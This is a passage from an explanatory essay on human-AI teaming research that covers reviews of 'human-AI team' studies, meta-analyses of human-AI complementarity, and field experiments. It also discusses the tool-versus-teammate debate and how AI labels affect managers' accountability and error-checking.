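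Feeling that a machine is a teammate is neither sufficient nor necessary to make it one, but the feeling can still affect how well people work. Lyons and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human groups in which liking the other members, commitment to the task and pride in the group were each related to performance. Doing well also makes teams more cohesive. With machines, the feeling could make someone more willing to correct a misunderstanding, or to accept bad advice, as in the desert.

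The feeling is therefore worth measuring, as long as someone also records what the machine does. Attig and colleagues point out that industrial work can produce good results even when people find the cooperation unpleasant. Their cooperativity scale can help locate a fault. If people find a robot communicative but unpredictable, its designers know to work on its movements before adding more messages. The two programs in the Hanabi study were partners for only two games each, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would feel after a year beside the same machine. The factory worker might score the robot at 2 in the first week and 5 by the summer, and a manager would still need to check the parts to see whether their teamwork had improved too.

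## Do the arrangements studied as teams meet the criteria, and does it matter?

Researchers have published many experiments on "human-AI teams", but they use that name for very different arrangements. A manager who wanted to know whether closer teamwork with a factory robot produces better parts would first have to work out which experiments involved anything like a worker and a robot adjusting to each other.

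Hughes and Habli attempted this sorting in July 2026. They searched three databases for papers published up to April 2025 that contained "human-AI team" or a longer form such as "human-AI teaming", and found 552 records. After removing duplicates, papers on other subjects and a few they couldn't obtain, they had 252. In 111 of those, the phrase referred only to the performance of some system that included people and AI, with no further information about the arrangement, so they dropped them. They also excluded papers about building AI systems and papers without experiments, which left 57. Four of those had no AI in the experiment, so the final sample was 53 papers reporting 54 studies.

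They then described each study by four features that psychologists use for human teams: the type of interdependence, whether members could swap roles, who led, and how information flowed. They treated studies that matched on all four as the same kind of team. Five kinds had at least three studies each, and together they cover 42 of the 54 studies.

| Kind of team | Studies | How the members work | Example |
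|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person and one AI act in sequence, and one of them, usually the person, is in charge | The AI suggests what a picture shows and the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work at the same time and share the lead | An AI navigator and a human pilot and photographer fly a mission |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI with different roles go back and forth, with one in charge | A person and an AI cook meals in a video game |
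| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI with the same role go back and forth and share the lead | A person and an AI play football with cars |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members with the same role work at the same time and share the lead | Several people and an AI answer quiz questions |

In one of the AI-assistant studies, the AI labels a picture of something like a golf ball or a hard-to-recognise breed of dog. The person sees the label and gives the final answer. In another, the person estimates a house price from a description, sees the AI's estimate, and then gives a final figure. In both cases the AI has finished its work before the person decides, so it can't adjust to the decision. The person could also have done the whole task alone. The AI gives advice in 15 of these 18 studies. In one of the other three, a game, the player chooses where to put a computer-controlled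 fighter, which then kills monsters by itself.

The flying mission is like the synthetic teammate's mission, except that the AI is the navigator. No member could complete the mission alone. The same is true in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where the person and the AI can each do only some of the steps, such as chopping or frying, and the person tells the AI which steps an order needs.

In the car football game *Rocket League*, the person and the AI could each do the other's job. They pass the ball to each other, and whichever has it can take the lead. In the quiz, three or four people and an AI answer separately, then compare answers and agree on one.

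### What a strict definition removes

Hughes and Habli point out that a strict reading of the definitions would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46 per cent). It would exclude the 18 studies of AI assistants because it is hard to say how the assistants are more than tools. It would exclude the other seven, which involve car football or quizzes, because the team members have interchangeable roles and Berretta and colleagues' definition requires "unique" capabilities.

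The case for removing the assistants is much stronger than the case for removing the other seven. Two rescuers with the same training can search a hillside as a team, and the football partners adjust to each other every few seconds. If uniqueness is not a requirement, the number of doubtful studies falls from 25 to 18, which is a third of the sample.

Even that figure depends on debatable coding. Hughes and Habli list the quiz as intensive work, but by their own summary the AI suggests an answer, which the people consider before they make the group's decision. The AI therefore seems to be advising several people rather than working intensively with them. On the other hand, they class an earlier study of the card game Hanabi as sequential, presumably because the players take turns, although each hint changes what the partner does next.

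The first author screened the papers and coded the studies alone, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. But Hughes and Habli published every code, which lets readers spot cases like these. Their search also required the words "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and therefore missed research on "human-autonomy" and "human-agent" teams, including the main experiments with the synthetic teammate.

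The share of doubtful teams might be higher among all the papers that use the phrase. The 111 papers that did not describe the arrangement were excluded before coding, and it seems unlikely that many of them were close studies of teamwork.

Hughes and Habli's practical worry is that findings won't transfer from one arrangement to another. For example, knowing how a person and an AI can share the lead in car football is little help in understanding picture labelling, where the person always makes the final decision.

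### Students, simulators and hidden people

O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 studies avoids part of this problem because it included only experiments that met its own requirements for interdependence and autonomy. Its weakness is that, according to O'Neill, all the research took place in laboratories, where student teams formed for the experiments did simulated tasks with limited consequences. These studies could hardly have shown whether people work differently with machines when they have something to lose.

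The 76 papers are also less varied than their number suggests. Eighteen used the simulator in which the synthetic teammate flew, and another 15 used the one built around RoboLeader and similar agents. A quirk of either simulator could therefore affect a good part of the evidence. The reviewers also counted papers separately if they analysed different variables from the same experiment.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, which covers 104 studies from 2015 to 2025, describes a shift since 2020 towards applied and higher-stakes settings. However, a study of high-stakes work may not itself involve high stakes. In Hughes and Habli's sample of 54 studies, for instance, the healthcare study had four people and an AI diagnose and treat a patient in a simulation. None of the 54 took place in an ordinary workplace: 29 were experiments or simulations, 17 used commercial games, six used games that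 researchers had built for the purpose, and two took place in educational settings.

In some experiments, a researcher or participant plays the machine while the other team members believe they are working with software. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports an example with all-human teams.

Having a hidden person play the machine is a sensible way to study how people treat a partner they believe to be a machine, or to try out a machine that nobody can build yet. But it can't show that a machine could do the job. The hidden person understands badly worded requests and may notice that a teammate is in trouble, so the group can meet every criterion for a team because of abilities the supposed machine doesn't have. The synthetic teammate, by contrast, was real software, and it sometimes stopped answering.

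### Does more teamwork give better results?

O'Neill reports that, across the 76 studies, interdependence led to positive outcomes and agents with more autonomy tended to do better. Training people and agents to work as a team helped consistently. The quality of communication helped more consistently than its frequency, and agents were no more useful on very difficult tasks than on easier ones. Most of the studies (70) measured performance.

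The review also cites an experiment that bears directly on one criterion. In 2017, Walliser and colleagues found that people working with an autonomous agent performed better and felt more positive when their outcomes and the agent's depended on each other. This result goes further than the desert survival experiment, which showed that a shared evaluation changed how students felt and whose advice they took, but did not measure how good the teamwork was.

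These findings favour the criteria, but they can't show what happens when an arrangement becomes a team. O'Neill and colleagues included only studies they already considered to be about teams, so a finding that more autonomy helps would come mostly from comparing machines with some autonomy to machines with more. An adviser at level 4 would usually not be in the sample. O'Neill's summary also gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

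Comparisons with all-human teams are even harder to interpret. O'Neill reports that teams with a machine tended to do worse. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, all-human teams also performed significantly better overall and gained more from practice. On easy tasks, however, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It grew as the work became harder and required more coordination, which one would expect if the machine's weakness was teamwork.

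*Who/What Is My Teammate?* (2021) found the opposite. In NeoCITIES, a simulation in which teams allocate emergency services, teams that mixed people with AI scored higher than all-human teams and understood the situation better. People's impressions of how well their team thought together did not predict how well it performed.

The two results needn't conflict, because replacing a person with a machine changes several things at once. A program can raise the score by being very good at choosing which fire engine to send, even if it is a poor teammate, or lower the score by flying badly, even if it communicates well. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers would have to keep the machine's skill constant and change one criterion. Rebensky's four drone conditions came close to doing this for permission to act. For mutual adjustment, researchers could compare two versions of the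 same program, one of which ignores what its partner has just done.

### Beating the better partner

Most experiments with current AI test something simpler, whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. This is called complementarity. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat it as the goal of teaming, reasoning that if the pair does no better than one of its members, one might as well use that member alone.

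Helping the person is much easier than achieving complementarity, as an invented example shows. A drone's classifier and its operator both judge whether each of 100 pictures shows a hiker. The classifier gets 90 right, the operator gets 80 right, and they both get the same two wrong. So they are both right on 72 pictures and disagree on the remaining 26.

If the operator settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will be right about 85 pictures on average, five more than the operator alone but fewer than the classifier alone. To beat the classifier, the operator has to settle at least 19 of the 26 disagreements correctly. If the operator gets all ten of the classifier's mistakes wrong too, the pair cannot get more than 90 right by choosing between their answers. Complementarity therefore requires the partners to make different mistakes and to have a way to tell which of them is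 right. Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that clinical teams can do this when the clinicians have learned to question the AI and the AI gives evidence for its answers.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Most of the AI was of the older kind that predicts or classifies. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

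The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. This time, AI agents searched for papers, screened the abstracts, reviewed the full texts and extracted the numbers, and they will continue to do so as new papers appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage after the search.

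| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 | 95% confidence interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures would mean that people score about five points higher with the AI than without it, but that the person and AI together score three or four points lower than the better of the two alone. The second figure comes from far fewer results, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

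The pattern looks a lot like the operator with the coin. People gained a great deal when the AI was better than they were, but not when it was worse. One would expect this if people can't fully evaluate the advice they get. They improve when the advice is better than their own judgement, but they also reject some correct advice.

Neither analysis tests teaming. Papers in the 2026 analysis had to include an experiment in which people and generative AI worked together on a task and performance was measured. An experiment in which people asked a chatbot a question and copied out the answer could qualify. A negative result for "human-AI combinations" therefore doesn't show that human-AI teams fail.

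One finding that comes closer is that results were better, by both comparisons, when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this was an exploratory analysis and that experiments with divided work may differ from the others in many ways. People and machines can also divide work without being a team, like the drone and the rescue party in separate valleys. So the finding could mean that partners do better when they depend on each other, or only that it helps to give each job to whichever is better at it, as Fitts suggested in 1951.

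### Sales calls, support desks and advertisements

Researchers have run some experiments with people doing their ordinary jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without a custom-built chatbot. The agents and the chatbot divided the work, and the arrangement mainly benefited the more expert agents.

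In another study, a chatbot helped customer-support staff in real time. Their productivity rose by 15 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent among the less experienced. The most skilled gained almost nothing, and the quality of their conversations sometimes fell slightly. The review concludes that divided work suits experts and side-by-side help suits novices. This is plausible, but the studies it compares covered different jobs and used different software, so the contrast may have some other cause.

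The support study tested advice, since the chatbot helped staff who remained responsible for the conversation. The sales study tested a division of labour. Both studies compared having the AI with not having it, so they can't show whether a more team-like version of the same AI would have done better or worse.

Giving a group access to an AI doesn't make the AI a member. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), researchers divided 435 professionals and students into 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some shared a single point of access to ChatGPT, and some had one for each member. This design can show whether a human team benefits from a tool and how many points of access it needs, but not what happens when the AI has its own part of the work.

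Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, came much closer to testing a team. They recruited 2,234 people online and gave each of them either a human partner or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. In a shared workspace, both partners could send messages, write and edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. Every ten seconds the software prompted the AI to decide whether to act. Only people could submit a finished advertisement. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI until the end, although about 95 per cent of those with an AI had guessed.

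The AI in this experiment could act without a request, and each partner could see and change what the other had just done. This arrangement therefore meets the test of mutual adjustment much better than one in which an AI labels a picture and stops. The partners shared a goal, and the best work could win a $100 prize. Their roles were less distinct, because either partner could do nearly everything.

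People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements each than people with a human partner. The published totals work out at roughly 5.8 advertisements for a person with an AI and 3.9 for each person in a human pair, so a human pair still made more in total, at nearly eight. The AI replaced part of a second person's output, and no second person had to be paid.

Independent raters preferred the text from the pairs with an AI and the pictures from the human pairs. The texts from the pairs with an AI were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of pairs performed about equally well.

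People also sent 56 per cent more messages when working with the AI, but made 73 per cent fewer edits of their own, because they often told the AI what to change and let it do so. In human pairs, those who exchanged more social messages, such as apologies for a delay, tended to produce more. In pairs with an AI, people who sent more social messages tended to produce worse advertisements, and those who sent more messages about the task tended to produce better ones. The study did not assign people to a style of messaging, so those who sent more social messages may already have been worse at advertising. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people should treat an AI like a human colleague to work well with it.

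The experiment doesn't show whether the teamwork caused the extra output. It had no group of people working alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, and no group whose AI only gave advice when asked. A person with an ordinary chatbot might have made just as many advertisements. The participants were also recruits doing a one-off task, not marketing staff at work, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A current model might be much better at writing and at judging pictures, which could change the comparison with human pairs without making the AI any more of a teammate.

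### Why success doesn't make a team

Success and teamwork can occur separately, so complementarity does not determine whether a pair is a team, even if the pairs that achieve it are the ones worth having. A football team that loses every match is still a team, even if its best player would have done better in another sport. Someone who averages a human forecaster's prediction with a computer model's may get a better prediction than either. The pair would then achieve complementarity without teamwork, because the forecaster and the model never communicated.

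Complementarity also depends on circumstances that have little to do with how the partners work. The operator and the drone might do better than the classifier in fog, when the classifier mistakes rocks for people, but worse in clear weather. If complementarity defined a team, the operator and the drone would be a team only in fog, even though they worked the same way in clear weather.

For some partners, we learn almost nothing by comparing their joint performance with what each can do alone. A rescuer and a walking robot can carry a stretcher together but not alone, so they would pass this test even if they dropped the patient. It would be more useful to compare them with another pair, or with the same pair a month earlier.

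There are also reasons other than complementarity to keep a person and a machine together. Gonzalez and colleagues themselves argue that people must set the goals and approve important decisions, because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm. A hospital might therefore want a doctor to decide with an AI's help even if the pair made slightly more mistakes than the AI alone, and so failed to achieve complementarity in accuracy.

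## Should machines be called tools instead?

If a doctor and an AI reach a wrong diagnosis together, the hospital can discipline the doctor and the patient can sue, but nobody can discipline or sue the AI. Some writers conclude that machines don't belong on teams and should be called tools instead.

Critics make three complaints about the word "team". The first is that it is inaccurate, because machines lack something every team member must have. The second is that it leads designers to imitate people when a different design would work better. The third is that it obscures who is accountable for mistakes. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because whether the word is accurate doesn't determine whether it does harm, such as leading people to blame the wrong party.

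### What robots lack

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made an early case against calling robots teammates. They compared robots with the successful teammates described in research on human teams, and argued that robots lack human-like mental models and a sense of self. They thought people might therefore find robots untrustworthy and reject them. In 1996, Nass had helped run the desert survival experiment, in which students readily came to feel like a team with a computer.

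In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes Groom and Nass with approval: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They thought the word "teammate" was part of the problem, because people who hear it expect the robot to fill a human role, and when it can't, "a negative response is unavoidable".

Much of this is a forecast, and some of it is out of date. A current language model can follow and explain a plan far better than a robot could in 2007, which weakens the point about mental models. How the lack of a self would affect a robot's work is less clear. A robot with no needs has nothing to put aside for the team, but this is close to the argument that a teammate must have something to lose.

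Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates because computers are not people. In his view, Neil Armstrong was in charge when he landed on the Moon, and the Lunar Module was not his partner. The da Vinci surgical robot is not a teammate either, because the surgeon guides its instruments from a console. He calls such machines "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control, however much they do automatically. These examples show that impressive automation isn't enough to make a team. But the da Vinci would fail most definitions of a teammate anyway, so it is little help in judging a drone that breaks off its search to check a gully for its operator.

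Some military writers object only to loose use of the word "team". Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department, criticise a British defence ministry paper that described human-machine teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. They imagine an operator flying a drone whose software recognises targets. The operator passes a target's position to the artillery, which destroys it. This fits the description because a person, an AI and a robot are well integrated. But the operator and the drone have no shared picture of the situation and never renegotiate who does what. Rickli and colleagues argue that the term means nothing if it covers every such arrangement.

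They would reserve "team" for the far end of a range that runs from tool use through collaboration. They place Project Maven, US military software that flags objects in surveillance footage, between a tool and a collaborator. They consider the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one, closer to a teammate but still not one.

A human factors expert whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed saw little use in this standard. Machines differ from people, so the requirements for human teams may be the wrong test for them. Gonzalez and colleagues also avoid the test by using "teaming" to mean an adaptive process of working together. They say that treating an AI as a prospective teammate doesn't imply that it has human-like agency. People already use "team" in a similar way for horses that pull a plough together.

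This is a good answer to the objection that the word is inaccurate. But a definition in a journal has little effect on what office workers think when a manager introduces an AI as the newest member of the team, so the word could still mislead them.

### Microscopes and bulldozers

Shneiderman worries more about how designers think than about how people talk, and doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates. Shneiderman uses the term "Nass's fallacy" for the inference that because people respond socially to computers, designers should make computers more like people. Shneiderman argues that Nass and his colleagues never considered whether another design might work better.

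One example is a rescue robot whose designers had it interpret its own video and text the operators a description. A person who crawls into a collapsed building has to describe it in words, but a robot with a camera can send pictures, which would have shown the operators more, and sooner. Shneiderman would rather designers start from what computers do unusually well, such as searching huge databases and sensing things that people can't, and build "supertools" in the tradition of the microscope and the bulldozer. One such tool, the Bloomberg Terminal, fills a trader's screens with financial data and has more than 300,000 users, who each pay $20,000 a year.

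The robot that sent text messages is a fair warning, but designing for teamwork doesn't have to produce robots like that. The virtual hose that helped win the Virtual Robotics Challenge came from designing for interdependence, and no human colleague could have offered anything like it. The terminal's sales show that traders find it useful, but not that they would do worse with a more team-like version. To settle this, someone would have to build both designs for the same job and compare them.

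Shneiderman also argues that people are the creative force, and that scientific papers always have human authors, however powerful the instruments. This argument is weaker now that a coding agent can choose its own research questions and write papers on them, though not very original ones. Authorship also depends partly on who will take responsibility for the work, so the names on a paper don't reliably show who had the ideas.

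Copying a human job can also give workers help that they don't want. ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) describes a Stanford study in which researchers told 1,500 workers in 104 jobs what AI could do in their work and asked what would help. Law clerks, for example, liked the idea of a system that checked whether cases were progressing adequately. But workers often rejected the tasks that technical experts considered most suitable, such as verifying customers' credit ratings for sales representatives. A company that creates an AI "sales representative" could easily start by automating a task that sales representatives don't want AI to do.

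### An invoice for $48,000

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where an AI agent called Heath Ledger handles invoices. The agent has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a short memo, and recommends that a manager approve, reject or hold the payment. It can't release the money without the manager's approval.

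Now suppose the agent makes a mistake. The company ordered goods for $4,800, but the supplier's invoice is for $48,000. The agent misreads the order, reports that the amounts match, and recommends approval. The manager has 40 memos to finish before lunch. The manager could open the order with one click but signs without doing so, and the company pays ten times what it owes.

| Who might answer for it | If the agent is a tool | If the agent is a team member |
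|---|---|---|
| The agent | Nobody blames it, though its output was wrong | It did its job badly |
| The manager | Approved a payment without checking the figures | Missed a mistake in someone else's work |
| Whoever built or installed the agent | Supplied or chose a faulty product | Easy to forget, because the agent seems to be the one at fault |

If the agent is a tool, the manager is like someone who sent out a budget with a wrong formula in the spreadsheet. The program produced the figure, but the manager was responsible for checking it.

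If an agent counts as a team member, its manager was supervising it when a mistake happened, and people are likely to ask what went wrong with the agent. In an interview quoted in MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager at a company with an agent named Kevin described people asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Another manager told Wiles and colleagues that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

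Blaming the agent achieves no more than punishing a drone would. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", in which people feel the AI is responsible but only people and organisations can face the consequences. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like language can also shift perceived agency away from a system's developers and the institutions that use it. In this case, the company might spend a week asking why the agent made the mistake before anyone asked the supplier whether the software often confuses amounts.

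Calling the machine a teammate doesn't have to excuse the manager, though. If a human clerk had misread the order, the clerk would be responsible for misreading it and the manager for signing it without looking, and the clerk's blame wouldn't reduce the manager's. The manager escapes some of the blame only if people treat it as a fixed amount and assign part of it to a machine that can't be held accountable.

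The tool description can be unfair in a different way. Perhaps the finance director had set a pace of two minutes a memo, knowing that the agent sometimes misread decimal points. Calling the agent a tool then makes the manager's signature look decisive, even though the director knew more and could have changed more. To assign blame fairly under either description, the company has to find out who could have known about the fault and who had the time and authority to stop the payment.

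Changing a name can help when the new one is accurate. Shneiderman reports that the US Air Force replaced "unmanned aerial vehicle" with "remotely piloted vehicle" to make responsibility clearer. The new name is accurate because a person flies the aircraft remotely. A similar change would help less with the invoice agent, because nobody directs it between one memo and the next.

### Does the label change what people do?

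Wiles and colleagues tested this with 813 managers in finance and human resources. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the introduction varied. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and some that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

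Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main results. Differences appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In the survey before the experiment, 23 per cent of 1,261 managers worked at such companies.

| Managers at companies with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
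|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their corrections that were right. It fell by about 16 per cent, which is worrying because the managers were the last check on the documents. They also reviewed ALEX-3's drafts less accurately than Alex's, so the word "employee" can't explain the result by itself. Company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI didn't explain it either.

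There are reasons to be careful with this result. It comes from about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label, if the share of such companies was the same in the experiment as in the survey. The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may check a familiar assistant less closely whatever they call it. Some of the extra requests for review may have been sensible, since the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half the errors. Managers also had to divide 100 points of accountability, so giving the AI more meant giving someone else less.

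Other experiments suggest that people blame the human more when the partner is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they had to imagine being that human. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, which seems to explain the difference.

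Nyilasy and colleagues changed the partner and not the label, so their result doesn't directly contradict the ALEX-3 result, although it looks like the opposite. Their participants blamed the human more even though the scenario described the AI as a member of the team, so the word "team" evidently doesn't always reduce the blame people receive. However, the managers at companies with AI on the chart took less responsibility for ALEX-3's drafts than for Alex's. They may have picked up the habit at work, or supervising an AI may feel different from working beside one, but we can't tell which from either study.

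The evidence on effort is weaker. People sometimes try less hard in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes two experiments with 400 people each, one on choosing start-ups to invest in and one on moderating online content. According to the title, people loaf more when the AI is presented as a teammate rather than a tool, but the data description doesn't give the size of the effect.

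Two other studies examined effort without comparing labels. In one, reported by The Psychologist, people who searched images for defects with a robot found about three in five, while those working alone found about four in five. Both groups spent similar amounts of time searching and believed they had tried hard. *Generative AI as a Teammate*, by Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, describes seven groups of four people who brainstormed with a chatbot, and concludes that AI does not inherently increase loafing. With only 28 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

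Whether people want to use a "teammate" is also uncertain. In an experiment from *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students imagined that an AI, described as either a tool or a teammate, had joined their team. Students credited the "teammate" with more ability to think and feel, and those who credited the AI with more of this ability tended to have a better opinion of it. Apart from that benefit, the teammate label lowered ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.27 points, its expected ease of interaction by 0.42, and students' willingness to interact with it by 0.35. The two effects largely offset each other.

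The evidence is thin. Only the experiment with ALEX-3 measured how well working managers caught errors under different labels, and it found an effect in just one subgroup. Most participants in the other experiments were imagining an AI, and none of the experiments followed people who had worked with a "teammate" or a "tool" for months.

### The dog on the team

Terri Griffith, in *AI Gives You Superpowers, but it's not Robin to Your Batman*, argues that AI should be treated as a suite of tools because people and AI have no joint accountability and only the people get to choose whether they work together. But both points are also true of search dogs, which rescuers count as members of their teams.

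Suppose a police dog signals that a suitcase contains drugs. An officer searches the suitcase and finds nothing, and the passenger who owns it misses a flight. Nobody holds the dog responsible. The passenger may ask whether the officer misread the signal, whether the trainer did a poor job, or whether the police had tested the dog properly. Calling the dog a member of the team doesn't obscure these questions, because everyone knows that a person has to answer for what the dog does.

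Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, thinks that designers could learn from human-animal partnerships. A dog's handler guides it, reads its alerts, and comes to trust it by learning how it reacts. People also credit animals with less intelligence than humans, so they may be less frustrated when an animal fails. This is a good answer to Groom and Nass, who feared that the word "teammate" would raise expectations that no robot could meet, because people would expect much less of a robot that was a teammate in the way a dog is.

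The comparison has limits. Lum lists the inability to use natural language as a similarity between animals and robots, but many machines can now use it. A dog can only signal that it has smelled something, while the invoice agent can write a fluent memo explaining why the manager should pay. People also have long experience of what dogs can't do. And a dog can get hurt, so the example won't persuade anyone who thinks a teammate must have something at stake.

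### What the word "tool" hides

The invoice agent keeps working when the manager is away, whereas a bulldozer does nothing until its driver moves the controls. The agent can ask colleagues for missing documents and schedule an invoice for the next payment run. A manager who thinks of it as a kind of spreadsheet has little reason to find out what it has already requested or scheduled, and may ask for the same document again.

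The airline pilots who lost their altitude limits had similar trouble, though they did not mistake the cockpit software for a colleague. People who think of the software as just another instrument can easily overlook this kind of poor coordination.

Shneiderman could reply that better displays and controls would solve this, and that nobody needs the word "team" to design them. This is probably right, and Shneiderman even recommends building proven features from teammate designs into devices that people control. An invoice agent designed this way might list everything it had scheduled and let the manager cancel any of it. Someone designing for teamwork would want the same list, so the two sides may disagree more about the name than the design.

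Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate between "tool" and "teammate" sterile and suggest "sidekick" instead. Griffith's title rejects almost exactly that comparison. The company would still face the same decision about its invoices if it used a new word. Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and setting standards so that managers check for themselves instead of asking for another review. For the invoice agent, that person would need to know that it misreads decimal points and have the authority to slow down approvals until someone had fixed the problem.
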